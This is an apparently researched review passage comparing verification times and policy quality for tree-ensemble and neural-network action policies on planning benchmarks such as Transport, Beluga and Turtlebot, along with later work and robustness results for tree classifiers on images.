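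The questions suit network verifiers better than Veritas in one respect because they contain linear constraints such as y − x = 3. These describe slanted regions, and Veritas accepts only boxes. Jain and colleagues encoded each constraint by adding one tree to the ensemble for every pair of integer values that breaks it. Each added tree penalizes the action in question so heavily that it cannot be chosen. If x and y each range from 0 to 9, seven of the 100 pairs satisfy y − x = 3, so the encoding needs 93 extra trees. With three variables, the number of combinations rises to 1,000. The encoding works well only when each constraint involves few variables, as is usual in these benchmarks.

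For continuous variables, Jain and colleagues divided each variable's range into intervals at the ensemble's own thresholds. The output cannot change within an interval, so the verifier can treat all values in it alike. This encoding takes more computation because its size grows with the square of the number of thresholds for each variable.

### Quality and verification time

On the planning benchmarks, most tree policies agreed with their teachers close to 100% of the time and matched them in reward and goal-reaching. The exception was Beluga, where a high-quality tree policy was sometimes difficult to train. If a Beluga tree policy is faster to verify, it may therefore also be a worse policy.

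Jain and colleagues verified the tree policies faster than their neural teachers in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude. They proved some tree policies safe in seconds, while the search on the teacher reached the 12-hour limit. The exception was a boosted policy for Transport, whose teacher had a hidden-layer size of 16. It took longer to verify than the teacher when the policy could select actions that were impossible in the current state.

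A timeout gives only a lower limit on the speed ratio. If a tree policy takes 10 seconds to verify and its teacher reaches the 12-hour limit, the tree policy is at least 4,320 times faster to verify.

Part of the trees' advantage comes from the solver, Veritas. Jain and colleagues also verified the tree policies with Z3 and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for integer programs. Gurobi was competitive on the smallest Blocksworld problems, but Veritas was at least ten times faster than both on all the others. With a general solver, the 10-second tree policy in the example would take at least 100 seconds to verify, and trees would lose any lead of less than tenfold.

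The study's nuXmv results depend less on this choice. nuXmv is a general tool for verifying systems that move from state to state, and it can handle both kinds of policy once a user translates them into its language. It was often competitive on tree policies, and some of its algorithms beat the Veritas-based method when policies could choose only possible actions. On neural policies, it succeeded only in finding unsafe paths in Transport. Because nuXmv is not specialised for either kind of model, these results support the view that the tree policies themselves were easier to reason about.

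### How fair the comparison was

The comparison's weakest point is that Jain and colleagues used only one specialised network verifier. König's experiments showed that this can understate what network tools can do. Jain and colleagues also ran everything on CPUs, so their result does not show how the tree policies would compare with networks verified by α,β-CROWN.

It is unclear how much α,β-CROWN would help. Marabou did relatively well at large radii in König's study, and the regions in policy verification can also be large. The method also makes many separate queries, so the start-up time of a GPU tool could matter. But α,β-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu instance in VNN-COMP 2025, and the ACAS Xu networks also choose between actions from a few inputs. A stronger network verifier could plausibly overturn a tenfold lead, but would be less likely to overturn a lead of several thousandfold.

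Breaking ties in favour of smaller trees is reasonable, because a user should prefer whichever of two equally good policies needs less computation, but the same rule should apply to networks. Jain and colleagues verified teachers of several sizes and compared each with its own tree policies, instead of comparing the fastest acceptable model of each kind. The Transport exception, which had a small teacher, suggests that comparing the fastest acceptable models could change the result for some problems.

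The tree policies also depended on the networks for their training. For most benchmarks, Jain and colleagues ran the teacher network from 5,000 random start states and recorded the value it gave to every action, which is more informative than the chosen action alone. In the original version of Transport, they wrote a policy by hand, trained a network to imitate it, and then trained the trees to imitate the network. Trees that learn without a teacher might perform worse or be larger.

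None of the ensembles had more than 30 trees, so the study does not test the sizes at which Calzavara and colleagues expect exact verification to fail. But 30 trees were usually enough to match the network on these problems.

### Turtlebot

The Turtlebot results need separate treatment because some tree policies behaved differently from their teachers. Jain and colleagues took two neural policies from earlier work, which had proven that one never drives into a wall directly in front of it and shown that the other sometimes does. They checked whether each policy could hit an obstacle when it started K steps away.

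The researchers trained the trees on a million random sensor readings and selected the trees that agreed most often with the teacher. They could not select policies by reward because this benchmark, unlike the others, did not allow simulation runs.

With the safe teacher, verification time stayed about the same as K grew. The verifier found a small reason for safety that did not depend on the distance. With the unsafe teacher, the network and the boosted trees became harder to verify as the distance grew, but the random forests remained quick to verify.

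However, the trees that imitated the unsafe teacher were safe, because they turned instead of driving forward in the last step before the wall. Jain and colleagues attribute this to chance, since nothing in the training rewarded a departure from the teacher. The verifier had to find a collision for the network but prove that none existed for the trees, so the difference in verification time does not isolate the effect of the model type.

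Turtlebot also shows that average agreement is a limited measure of similarity, because two policies can agree on almost every reading but differ at the one step that determines whether the robot crashes.

Jain and colleagues hypothesize that tree ensembles often offer a better balance of quality and verifiability than neural networks, but only on problems small enough for complete verification to be realistic. They say that fully testing this hypothesis needs much more work.

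### Later work on the same kind of problem

The tree side of this comparison has since become faster. Schubert and Höller replaced predicate abstraction with a search that handles whole sets of states at once. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no questions about the bits that describe a state. The search begins with all start states and repeats the following steps:

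1. If the current set contains an unsafe state, report that the policy is unsafe.
2. Remove the goal states.
3. Sort the remaining states by the action that the policy chooses.
4. Compute every state that these actions can lead to.

If the search stops finding new states, the policy is safe. The verifier tracks the box of possible inputs as it goes through the trees, and it can stop early if every remaining combination of leaves leads to the same action. The version that sorts only the states reached so far worked especially well. On the existing tree benchmarks, it verified more policies than Jain and colleagues' method and took less time.

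Schubert and Höller cite Jain and colleagues for the claim that trees are easier to verify than networks, but don't test it independently. Their search requires integer variables with fixed limits, which rules out Turtlebot's continuous sensors.

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested a different replacement for ordinary networks. In a formula network, each hidden neuron computes "and" or "or" over yes/no values, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of the results. Like trees, these models replace slopes with discrete cases. The experiments used predicate abstraction on 26 benchmarks, with limits of 24 hours and 16 GB.

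The verifier reached a verdict on only 5 of the 26 neural teachers, compared with 12 of the formula networks trained to predict the teacher's action and 16 of those trained to predict its action values. Two of the largest reductions in verification time were from 1,523 to 35 seconds (about 44-fold) and from 22,528 to 43 seconds (about 520-fold). Putrich and colleagues used the general solver Z3 for the formula networks, so the advantage did not come from a specialised solver. Trees may therefore not be the only models that are easier to verify than ordinary networks in this setting.

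The results for the neural teachers show how misleading a timeout rate can be. Of the 21 undecided teachers, 18 turned out to be unsafe when Putrich and colleagues simply simulated them:

| Neural teachers | Number |
|---|---|
| Proven safe | 4 |
| Found unsafe by the verifier | 1 |
| Undecided, but unsafe in simulation | 18 |
| Undecided, with no unsafe run found | 3 |
| Total | 26 |

The timeout rate was 81%, but running simulations first would have reduced the undecided share to 12%. The problem probably affects Jain and colleagues' planning results less, because they discarded every neural teacher that was unsafe in simulation before verification. Putrich and colleagues also note that the two large speedups above involve formula networks that the verifier proved safe, so quick counterexamples do not explain the speedups.

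The selection favoured the formula networks. Putrich and colleagues chose each one from 12 training settings by its verification outcome, ranking proofs of safety first and timeouts last, while the teacher had only one attempt. The formula networks trained on action values were also often poor policies. On six benchmarks, even those that reached the goal most often did so at a rate at least 50 percentage points below that of their teachers.

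A policy that goes in circles can be safe without ever reaching the goal. The models trained to predict the teacher's action provide better evidence because they usually matched the teacher's quality. The verifier decided 12 of these models, still more than twice the number of neural teachers it decided.

The planning problems are small compared with image classification. In Putrich and colleagues' versions, the smallest Beluga problem has at least 10⁴ states and Transport has at least 10¹⁴. An MNIST image, with 256 brightness levels for each of its 784 pixels, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values. Verifying a policy also requires reasoning over many steps, so the difficulty does not depend only on the number of states. Still, the results are weak evidence about models with hundreds of features.

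### Image and tabular classifiers

Andriushchenko and Hein set trees beside networks on images in 2019, but they compared error rates rather than verification times. They trained boosted trees to withstand perturbations by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is cheap to compute. Their measure was robust test error, the share of test examples that the model misclassifies or that lack a proof of robustness. Subtracting it from 100% gives verified robust accuracy:

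| Dataset | ε | Robust test error of boosted trees | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.7% | 25.3% |

Andriushchenko and Hein described these errors as competitive with those of convolutional networks trained for provable robustness. Ordinary convolutional networks are far more accurate than trees on CIFAR-10. The gap probably narrows here because training for proofs at such large radii greatly reduces networks' ordinary accuracy. It may therefore be easier to find trees and networks with similar robustness than with similar accuracy, which would make a matched timing comparison on images more practical.

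The planning studies are only indirect evidence for tabular data because they measure reward and safety over a sequence of actions instead of test accuracy and local robustness. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Putrich and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for the networks. A direct test would compare the running time of Veritas on boosted trees with that of α,β-CROWN on multilayer perceptrons at matched accuracy.
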